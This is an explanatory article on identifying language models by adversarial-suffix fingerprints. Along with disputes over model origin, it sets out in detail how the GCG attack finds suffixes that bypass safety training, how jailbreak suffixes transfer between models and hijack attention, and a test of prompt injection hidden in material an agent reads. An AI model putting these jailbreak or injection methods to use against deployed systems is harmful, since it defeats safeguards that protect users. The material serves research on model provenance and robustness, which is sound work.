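# Adversarial suffixes as fingerprints of language models, from the GCG attack to tests of model origin

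## What it means to identify a language model from its answers

Language model fingerprinting comprises techniques for identifying which language model runs behind a service, or whether a developer built one model from another. A fingerprint is a set of inputs paired with the outputs a particular model gives. An examiner sends the inputs to a model of unknown origin and counts how many outputs match. Since 2024, several research groups have built fingerprints from adversarial suffixes, which are mostly unreadable strings of text that a search procedure adjusts until a particular model gives an answer chosen in advance. These strings first drew attention as a way to get chat models to comply with harmful requests. They are of interest for identification because they often have no effect on models other than the one they were adjusted for.

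The *reference model* is the model whose use somebody wants to detect, and the search for the optimised string is run on it. The *suspect model* is the model of unknown origin. A *trigger* is the whole prompt that the examiner sends, including the optimised string, and its *target* is the answer that the string should produce. The *match rate* is the share of triggers for which the suspect model gives the target.

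### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, "sun" is one token and "rises" is two (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *ProFLingo*, 2024). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Most services draw at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token.

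The probabilities depend on the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and on everything in the prompt. An outside examiner controls only part of that prompt. The operator of a service usually puts a *system prompt* before the user's words, with instructions about tone, task or persona, and wraps both in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. The examiner does not see the system prompt or the template, so a test that works on the bare model may fail on the same model inside a product.

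Developers also change the weights. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, *quantisation* stores the weights at lower precision so the model can run on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. Each resulting model is a *derivative*, and a reference model and all its derivatives form a *lineage*. A model trained independently is *unrelated*, even if it behaves similarly.

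Derivatives are common because they cost little to make. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours, which Jin and colleagues estimate would cost more than 13 million dollars at commercial cloud rates, whereas fine-tuning can run on a consumer graphics card. The Llama 2 models are *open-weight*, meaning that Meta published their weights, and many other developers release models this way. By April 2024 the repository Hugging Face held over 15,000 models related to Llama 2. Such releases come with conditions. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRAP* that the Llama 2 licence forbids some deceptive uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. To enforce such conditions, a developer must first find out which model a product runs.

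How hard it is to identify a model depends on what the examiner can access. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the examiner has the model's weights. *Grey-box* access exposes limited internal information, typically the probabilities of the output tokens, and *black-box* access allows only queries and answers. In fingerprinting, the examiner usually has white-box access to the reference model but only black-box access to the suspect model.

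### Models of disputed origin

Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The clues to its origin were circumstantial, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The upload's notes gave the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models, and the name could be short for "Mistral quantized". The model's score on one benchmark was also close to that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

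So the owner's statement settled the matter, rather than a test of the model's answers. The case is now the standard example in papers on fingerprinting, though they don't always describe it accurately. Jin and colleagues identify the leaked model as Mistral-Medium, a commercial product, and cite it to show that an owner may have no chance to watermark a model before it leaks. Mensch, however, called it only an old model and described the copy as watermarked.

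Llama3-V's behaviour did supply evidence of its origin. Two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer launched the model, which reads images as well as text, at the end of May 2024. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, built by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Both could also read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese manuscripts, and made the same mistakes in doing so. According to TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, a member of the Chinese team said that the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had never published the data. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims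 they copied Chinese project* reported that the students conceded their architecture was "very similar", apologised and took the model down.

The shared mistakes are the strongest part of this evidence. Two good models will agree on most correct answers because the answers are correct, and a common configuration file shows only that somebody copied a file. But an unrelated model would have had little reason to read the slips, let alone misread the same characters. Such mistakes turn up by luck, whereas an adversarial trigger is a way to produce them deliberately.

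A dispute in January 2026 had the opposite outcome. The South Korean company Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January Seokhyun Ko, who runs a rival company, alleged that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage disclosed its training records in a live broadcast the next day, and Ko apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

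Ko's evidence was white-box. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signal inside each layer, and found them almost parallel. He measured this with cosine similarity, cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the accuser's own later reanalysis, explains the error. LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and of similar size, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, also reached 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. When the analysts first subtracted each list's mean, which turns the measure into the Pearson correlation, Solar and GLM scored about 0.01 and Phi about 0.02, while INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM, stayed at 1.0. The reanalysis adds that LayerNorm weights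 alone can neither establish nor rule out descent.

A high similarity score, then, can't be interpreted without scores from unrelated models for comparison. This caution also applies to a July 2025 accusation that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reported that the anonymous accuser relied on a correlation of 0.927 between the models' attention parameters and on Qwen copyright notices in Huawei's published code. Huawei's laboratory denied having trained on top of another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The notices are evidence that Huawei reused code, which is a weaker claim than that it reused weights.

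### The same model, or the same lineage

Identifying a language model from its answers can mean testing whether a suspect model is exactly the reference model, or whether it descends from the reference model by fine-tuning. Gubri and colleagues test for an exact match, a task they call black-box identity verification. Their method, TRAP, uses a suffix that makes one model produce a chosen number. Jin and colleagues test for descent.

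The same experimental result can count as a success under one reading and a failure under the other. Suppose a trigger made for Llama 2 also produces its target on a fine-tuned Llama 2. This is a correct detection for someone tracing lineage, but a false positive for someone checking whether a service runs the original Llama 2. Error rates from papers on different questions are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are labelled "true positive rate".

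The line between exact identity and derivation is not perfectly sharp. A test of exact identity has to tolerate an unknown system prompt and unknown sampling settings, and Gubri and colleagues also want their test to keep working after small modifications to the model. The answer depends on the reference model too, since miqu-1-70b is the same model as Mistral's internal model at lower precision, but a heavily retrained derivative of Llama 2.

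Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's announcement did not mention this. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer discovered it within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy and reading the model's identifier in a request. A Cursor employee confirmed the base and put its share of the pretraining at about a quarter, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Because Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 but is not identical to it, a lineage test should accept it and a test for exact identity should reject it. Neither test could have shown wrongdoing, and Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership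 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

*Distillation* fits neither question well. A developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which passes on behaviour but not weights. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports such an allegation against Moonshot itself. Whether a fingerprint should respond to a distilled model depends on what the original model's owner wants to protect, which the owner has to decide before choosing triggers or thresholds.

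### What a fingerprint must do

A fingerprint is a list of *n* pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is a trigger and each *y* its target. The match rate of a suspect model *S* is the fraction of pairs for which *S*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ. The examiner declares a match when this rate reaches some threshold. Liu and colleagues call the two possible errors false matches, in which an unrelated model passes, and false misses, in which a copy or derivative fails.

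In *IPGuard*, a fingerprinting method for image classifiers, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) set out requirements that later researchers have largely kept. The fingerprint must work on the reference model. It must fail on unrelated models, which they call uniqueness. It must also survive changes that a thief or a customer is likely to make to the model, such as fine-tuning or compression, and it must not affect the model's accuracy. The accuracy requirement rules out watermarking in the strict sense, which trains an identifying mark into the model. Cao and colleagues cite a case in which 20 watermarked images lowered a classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. Making fingerprints must also be efficient, since an owner who frequently updates a model has to make new ones each time.

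Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, add that the operator of the suspect model must not be able to recognise the test queries. An operator who can tell a trigger from an ordinary question can simply refuse to answer it or send it to another model. Triggers made of unrelated tokens are clearly vulnerable to this kind of filtering.

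Uniqueness and robustness conflict. A trigger that depends on fine details of the weights will not work on an unrelated model, but a little fine-tuning may destroy it. One that depends on coarser features will survive fine-tuning, but may also work on unrelated models trained on similar data. Adjusting the threshold makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. Using more triggers reduces false positives, but by less than multiplying the probabilities suggests. If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of matching each of three triggers, and the matches were independent, its chance of matching all three would be one in a million. But a model that resembles the reference model closely enough to match one trigger is more likely to match the next, so only measurements on unrelated models give a usable false positive rate.

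### Why simpler tests fail

Asking a model to identify itself is the obvious test, but it is unreliable. Gubri and colleagues tried it on models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat named their makers correctly. Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model, answered that it was Meta's BlenderBot 3.0. Nous Research's fine-tuned version of Mixtral answered that it was OpenAI's InstructGPT, and OpenChat 3.5 that it was GPT-4. These three models probably answered wrongly because developers had fine-tuned them on other models' answers, including answers about identity.

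Better training could correct such mistakes but not the second weakness, which is that the operator writes the system prompt and can hide the model's origin with one sentence. When Gubri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in the system prompt that they were Claude, a model by Anthropic, both adopted that identity. When told that they knew nothing of OpenAI, both denied any connection with the company.

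A subtler test looks for habits, such as the numbers a model favours when asked for a random one, since language models, like people, are poor at inventing random numbers. Gubri and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from each of several models to the prompt "Write a random string composed of 4 digits." Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B answered "1234" every time, so this answer can't distinguish between the three, which are all fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA. It isn't unique to that family either, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave it in 1.3 per cent of its answers.

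Distinctive habits changed with the system prompt. Llama-2-13B-chat always produced 4529 under its default system prompt. Under three other system prompts, including one for an Xbox support agent, it always produced 4289. As a marketing assistant it gave 8273, and as a Shakespearean writing assistant it gave 2341. None of these prompts had anything to do with numbers. An examiner who does not know the system prompt therefore cannot know which number to expect.

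Gubri and colleagues also considered perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. A model's own writing should have lower perplexity under that model than other writing does, so the owner can collect text from the suspect, compute its perplexity under the reference model and compare the result with a threshold. The method needs fairly long answers (they allowed up to 512 tokens), and its accuracy varied with the subject of the prompts, but not in a consistent way. Biomedical questions worked best for recognising Llama-2-7B-chat and worst for Guanaco-7B.

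The examiner in the habit test cannot choose the answer and has to use the model's favourite number, which other models may share. If the examiner could instead pick a number at random and find a prompt that makes the reference model produce it, another model would be unlikely to give the same number to that prompt by chance. Work on image classifiers had already used this idea.

### Fingerprints of image classifiers

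An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. If all possible pictures are points in a space, the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the border between regions is the *decision boundary*. Two classifiers with equal accuracy agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, but their boundaries differ. An *adversarial example* is a picture that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to push it across the boundary into a wrong class.

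Cao and colleagues used the boundary as a signature. Their method, IPGuard, starts from a data point and moves it step by step along a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect, until it lies near the boundary. Points exactly on the boundary change class after the slightest modification of the model, while points far from it receive the same label from every competent classifier, so the owner records the labels of points in between. The owner later compares these with the labels that a suspect service returns. On a classifier for the large ImageNet collection, IPGuard took about 76 seconds to find a point, compared with about 20 minutes for an established attack that also searches for the smallest possible alteration. In tests on three image collections, it recognised copies that had undergone fine-tuning, retraining or compression, and it raised no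 false alarms on dozens of other classifiers.

All those copies began as the owner's weights. Lukas and colleagues took up a harder case, in which a thief queries the classifier, collects its labels and trains a fresh *surrogate* on them, much as in the distillation of language models. They looked for adversarial examples that transfer to surrogates but not to independently trained models, and called them *conferrable*. (In their paper "reference model" means an independently trained model, the reverse of its meaning here.) The score of an example *x* with target class *t* is

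Confer(*x*; *t*) = Transfer(surrogates, *x*; *t*) × (1 − Transfer(unrelated models, *x*; *t*)),

where Transfer is the share of a group of models that assign *x* to class *t*. An example that fools 90 per cent of the surrogates and 10 per cent of the unrelated models scores 0.81. If it fools 90 per cent of both, it scores 0.09 and is useless as evidence.

There is reason to expect such examples to exist because a surrogate learns from the source model's labels, including the errors. An independent model learns from the true labels, so it has no particular reason to make the same errors. To find the examples, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates and 18 independent models, optimised pictures against all of them together and kept those that scored at least 0.95. A single exception in either group lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so a picture had to fool every surrogate and none of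 the independent models.

On classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the method separated retrained surrogates from unrelated models perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. IPGuard scored 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to IPGuard, which was designed for modified copies. Lukas and colleagues also report that a thief can remove their fingerprint by taking a model pretrained on other pictures and adapting it with data from the right domain, or by adversarial training, which teaches a model from scratch to resist adversarial examples.

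Two obstacles made it hard to apply this work to language models. First, a search can change a pixel slightly in the direction of a gradient, but it can only replace a token with another token, so text needs a different search procedure. Second, training 18 independent classifiers of small images is affordable, but training 18 independent large language models just to make a fingerprint is far too expensive, though models published by other developers can replace some of them.

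### Why open weights favour the approach

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. The owner always has them, so even the owner of a secret model can make triggers and use them to look for leaks. Once the weights are public, anyone else can do the same, such as a licensing body, a journalist or a competitor who doubts that a "new" model is new. Nobody needs the developer's cooperation or any secret from the training process.

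An owner can also create triggers after deployment, as Gubri and colleagues stress, provided the original weights are still available. The same holds after a leak. A watermark, however, has to be added before the model leaves the owner's control, because the developer cannot add one to copies already in circulation. For the thousands of open-weight models released without any mark, the only options are a fingerprint of this kind or a direct comparison of weights. A direct comparison requires the suspect model's weights, which a commercial service will seldom provide.

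To prove a claim in public, a model's owner has to show the prompts that support it, and the other side can then train the model to ignore them. Jin and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of marks that rely on a few secret trigger phrases. An owner who finds triggers by search can instead publish one set as evidence and compute another for the next case.

The openness also helps whoever copied the model. They have the same weights and can compute the same gradients, so they can study how triggers arise and train the copy against the whole class of them before deploying it. Lukas and colleagues assumed an opponent of this kind, with full access to the source model and unlimited computing power, and under that assumption adversarial training defeated their fingerprint.

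## GCG, the 2023 method for finding adversarial suffixes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a search procedure for finding adversarial suffixes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an attack on safety training, and it worked on chat models where earlier searches had mostly failed. Fingerprinting needs the same kind of search, but the target output is harmless.

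Finding a suffix is hard because text is discrete. A search can only swap whole tokens, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, suffixes of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token change to one such suffix would take almost 640,000 runs of the model.

Inside the model, each token becomes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. Zou and colleagues remark that attacks on freely chosen embeddings are easy to build, but these embeddings usually correspond to no real token, and a public service accepts only text. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, search the continuous space and convert the result back into tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither could make a chat model produce any of the exact target strings.

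### Gradient-guided swaps before GCG

The approach that succeeded stays with real tokens and uses the gradient only to guess which replacements are worth making. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied it to classifiers that read text character by character. They write each character as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, all zero except for a 1 at the letter in question. Replacing *a* with *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. If *J* is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at its task, the estimated effect of the replacement is

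∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a.

One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) give this estimate for every letter at every position. In one of their examples, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the model's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent confidence.

HotFlip chose its changes by estimated loss, without computing the actual loss of each alternative, and it attacked models that sorted text into a handful of classes. It also needed a new search for each input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues instead searched for one string that would work in front of any input. Three words, "zoning tapping fiennes", lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive examples from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Their search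 also computed the actual loss of the most promising candidates before choosing among them.

Wallace and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a model that generates text, but they aimed only for a type of content rather than a specific text. They explain in a footnote that a strong model continues the user's input grammatically, which makes it "impossible to generate one specific target no matter the input". This is not a serious obstacle to fingerprinting, because the examiner writes the whole trigger and can optimise the string for one fixed prompt.

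*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) aimed to find out what a model already knows, rather than to attack it. It searches for words that, when added to a task, make a model fill in a blank with the right answer. At each step it takes one position in the string, uses the gradient to shortlist *k* replacement tokens, runs the model on each and keeps the best. With the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" added to each sentence, RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91 per cent accuracy and no further training. This showed that a nearly meaningless string could steer a model towards a chosen word.

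Getting a model to fill in a blank with one word achieves much less than getting it to write a chosen sentence. Shin and colleagues expected AutoPrompt to extend trivially to models that write from left to right, and technically it does. But when Zou and colleagues ran it against two chat models, it produced the exact target string in 25 per cent of cases on Vicuna-7B and 3 per cent on Llama-2-7B-chat.

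### The search, step by step

GCG measures progress by how improbable the model finds the target. If the target consists of the tokens *t*₁, …, *t*_H and *s* is the current suffix, the loss is

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t*₁ … *t*_H | prompt, *s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | prompt, *s*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁).

The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the target and rises as the target becomes less likely. "Prompt" here includes everything around the suffix that the model reads, such as the system prompt and the template. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, which started as a row of exclamation marks. The program then repeats the following steps, 500 times in their experiments.

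1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, this gives 20 lists of 32,000 numbers.
2. At each position it keeps the *k* tokens with the most negative entries, which are the ones that should lower the loss most. With *k* = 256, the pool holds 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 swaps from the pool at random. Each changes one token at one position.
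4. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and computes the true loss.
5. It adopts the altered suffix with the lowest loss.

The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best candidate, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The published version adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, and researchers usually keep the best suffix from the whole run.

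GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests across all positions. With the same compute per step, the share of target strings that the model produced exactly rose from 25 to 88 per cent on Vicuna-7B and from 3 to 57 per cent on Llama-2-7B-chat. This is probably because most positions have no good swap at any given moment, so a method that picks one in advance wastes many of its steps.

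These exact-string results matter more for fingerprinting than the better-known jailbreaking results in the same paper. For a jailbreak, any answer that complies with the request counts, so Zou and colleagues optimised only for an opening phrase of agreement, since a model that has begun to agree tends to continue. In the exact-string test, the model had to reproduce a given text exactly. These texts averaged 16 tokens, but a fingerprint can use a much shorter target. The optimised tokens made up the user's entire message, so it contained no instruction in ordinary language.

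The search works on token numbers, but the examiner sends text. The service's software may split that text into different tokens from those the search found, and the suffix may then fail. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, reject every candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. The position of the optimised tokens can also affect how well they work. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies the position, placing the tokens before or after the prompt, and Hofer and colleagues got their best preliminary results with optimised tokens on both sides of a fixed text.

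### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, *314*, *moon*, *fork*, *river* and *!*, and an examiner wants a two-token suffix that makes it answer *314*. The numbers in this example are invented. The examiner bars *314* from the suffix because many models would repeat it (Gubri and colleagues needed a similar filter for TRAP). The search starts from *! !*, which makes the model answer *314* with probability 0.02, so the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91.

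The program computes the gradient, whose entry for the current token *!* is 0.5 at the first position and 0.2 at the second. Subtracting the current token's entry from a new token's entry at the same position gives the estimated change in the loss. *Moon* has an entry of −1.9 at the first position, so the estimated change is −2.4 and the loss should fall to 1.51. With *k* = 2, the program keeps two tokens per position, giving a pool of four swaps, and draws three to test.

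| New suffix | Gradient entry of new token | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of *314* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *moon !* | −1.9 | 1.51 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| *fork !* | −0.4 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| *! river* | −1.2 | 2.51 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| *! moon* | −0.3 | 3.41 | not drawn | not drawn |

The swap with the best estimate, *moon !*, is actually the worst of the three. A method that relied on the gradient alone would choose it and halve the probability of the target. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position, it would have tested both swaps there and taken *fork !*, for a probability of 0.05. GCG tests swaps at both positions and takes *! river*.

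At the next step the program computes a new gradient, starting from *! river*. Suppose *moon* at the first position now raises the probability of *314* to 0.70, a loss of 0.36. *Moon* helps here even though it lowered the probability next to an exclamation mark, because each token's effect depends on the others. Since 0.70 is more than half, *314* is now the most probable answer, and software that always picks the most probable token will give it every time. Software that draws at random according to the probabilities will give it in seven cases out of ten. A real target usually has several tokens, and each has to be the most probable one at its position.

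The estimates fail because a gradient is a slope at one point, while a swap is a jump to a distant one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a more specific weakness. In terms of embeddings, the estimated change is the product of the gradient and the step from the old token to the new one:

*g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old) = |*g*| |*e*_new − *e*_old| cos θ.

A token can therefore rank highly because its embedding is far away, even if the step points in a poor direction, and the slope is least reliable over long steps. *TAO-Attack* prioritizes direction and treats step length separately, which reduces the number of iterations needed.

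### How far suffixes transfer

A suffix is *universal* if it works with prompts other than the one used in the search, and it *transfers* if it works on other models. Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that did both. To make a suffix universal, they summed the losses and gradients for 25 requests and searched for one suffix that lowered the total loss. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the resulting suffix worked on 88 per cent of the requests used in the search and on 84 per cent of 100 new ones.

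To help suffixes transfer to other models, they also added up the losses of several models. This is simplest when the models share a vocabulary, since the gradient lists then have the same length and order. Suffixes optimised on two sizes of Vicuna worked on 34 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, and one optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models together worked on 47 per cent. The paper's most quoted figures are 87 per cent for GPT-3.5, 47 per cent for GPT-4 and 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 2. These count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, which is why the GPT-3.5 figure is higher.

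Zou and colleagues suggest that the figure for GPT-3.5 is high because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers. If they are right, distillation passes on some of the weaknesses that suffixes exploit, and a model's fingerprint may also match models distilled from it. They did not test this explanation, but proposed doing so by distilling other commercial models in the same way and repeating the attack.

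They also found that transfer rose during the first half of a run and then declined, while the loss on the source models flattened out. They read this as a sign of overfitting, in which the later steps fit the suffix to details of the source models that other models lack. Someone who wants a jailbreak to work across models should therefore stop early. A fingerprint should work only on its source model, so its maker would search on one model and one prompt and let the search run longer.

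Later work found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco had no measurable effect on Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. All three were trained with *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat, whereas Zou and colleagues had seen nearly complete transfer from the small Vicuna to larger Vicuna models.

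The suffixes failed to transfer partly because some barely worked on the models they were optimised on. On Llama-2-13B-chat, suffixes optimised on that model raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 chat together, two produced no harmful answer from either. These results therefore show that GCG often fails on such models, as well as that its suffixes seldom transfer to others. Meade and colleagues also used a stricter test of success, in which a second model judged whether the answer was harmful, whereas Zou and colleagues had mainly looked for phrases of refusal.

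Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of transfer so far, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, by changing only the random seed of the search. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Transfer between models depended on the direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which resists jailbreaks fairly well, worked better on the more compliant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

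Ball and colleagues then looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work on new requests. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered little. Activity along the *refusal direction* was a better predictor. This direction is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed the activity far against this direction transferred best, and requests that barely activated this direction without a suffix were easiest to jailbreak.

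This finding limits what jailbreaking studies can show about fingerprints. Every safety-trained model has learned to refuse, so a suffix that suppresses refusal in one model may also do so in another, and many different answers count as success. When the target is an arbitrary number, the suffix has no such shared mechanism to exploit, and only one answer counts. Transfer rates from jailbreaking therefore probably overstate how often a fingerprint would match an unrelated model. However, Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes contained readable fragments, including one that amounted to an instruction to begin the answer as desired. Any model that follows instructions might obey such a fragment, so a trigger that contains one is poor evidence of identity.

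More recently, Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on agents, which are models that read emails or web pages and act through software tools. They hid instructions in the material an agent reads and used GCG to optimise the surrounding text. Attacks built on small open models (4 billion parameters) did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5. This test also defined success broadly, since the agent only had to carry out the hidden instruction.

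### Why some suffixes work with many prompts

The model's *attention*, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens when processing each token, partly explains the universality of suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20 and 60 per cent.

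The suffix acts mainly through the few template tokens between the user's message and the answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost all previously successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text only occasionally had an effect. They also took runs in which a jailbreak had failed and replaced the attention output at the template tokens with that from a successful run, which made most of the jailbreaks work.

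They then measured how much the suffix contributes at the last template token. Their *dominance score* is the share of the attention output there that comes from a given part of the prompt. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including jailbreaks written by hand, while the user's request contributed almost nothing. Across 350 suffixes, those with higher scores tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the 20th layer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62).

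A correlation of that size leaves much unexplained, but an intervention suggests that the link is causal. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Average universality rose from 11 to 21 per cent on Gemma 2 and from 2 to 9 per cent on Llama 3.1, with a smaller gain on Qwen 2.5, and the search took no more computation than before. When they weakened the strongest 1 per cent of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens, the success rate of GCG jailbreaks on Gemma 2 fell from 60 to 9 per cent, while scores on general tests dropped by about 2 points or less.

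These results cover different prompts on one model and do not explain transfer between models, but they still matter for fingerprints. If a suffix acts mainly through the template tokens, a service that uses an unfamiliar template changes the part of the prompt that the trigger depends on. An operator could also disable triggers by weakening the same attention links, with little effect on ordinary users, though Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this only on jailbreaks.

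### Cost, faster methods and larger models

GCG is slow because of the test runs in step 4. With 512 candidates per iteration and 500 iterations, one suffix takes 256,000 evaluations of the model. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to recover an unknown prompt from a model's output, reports roughly 490,700 forward passes per search. Meade and colleagues allowed each search up to 24 hours. A fingerprint made of many triggers requires a separate search for each.

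Many researchers have tried to reduce this computation. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, list variants that carry momentum from earlier steps, change several tokens at once or start from promising intermediate results. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a gradient predicted from the model's internal state during a forward pass, but still checks the true loss. The speedup can't be large at GCG's original settings, where each step uses one backward pass and 512 test runs, but it would matter more in a search with few candidates per step.

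Most of these variants have been shown to improve on GCG for jailbreaks, but the gain may not carry over to other targets. *GPT, But Backwards* kept the original GCG because it considered the newer versions too specific to jailbreaking. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, offers a more useful comparison for fingerprinting. In one experiment, the search had to find 15 tokens that made the model produce a sequence of ten randomly drawn tokens, with no other text in the prompt. A random target like this is close to what a fingerprint requires, and the search cannot reach it by exploiting the model's tendency to refuse or agree.

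The project gave every method the same amount of computation and used 33 published methods as a baseline. It also tuned the settings of 25 of them automatically, and the best result was a loss of 1.41 from a variant called I-GCG. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a better algorithm by its sixth attempt and reached a loss ten times lower by its 82nd. The advantage held on new random targets across five models. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. Access to the earlier work was important. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an agent that started with only GCG and an internet connection got no lower than 2.12, while one that had the whole collection reached 0.12.

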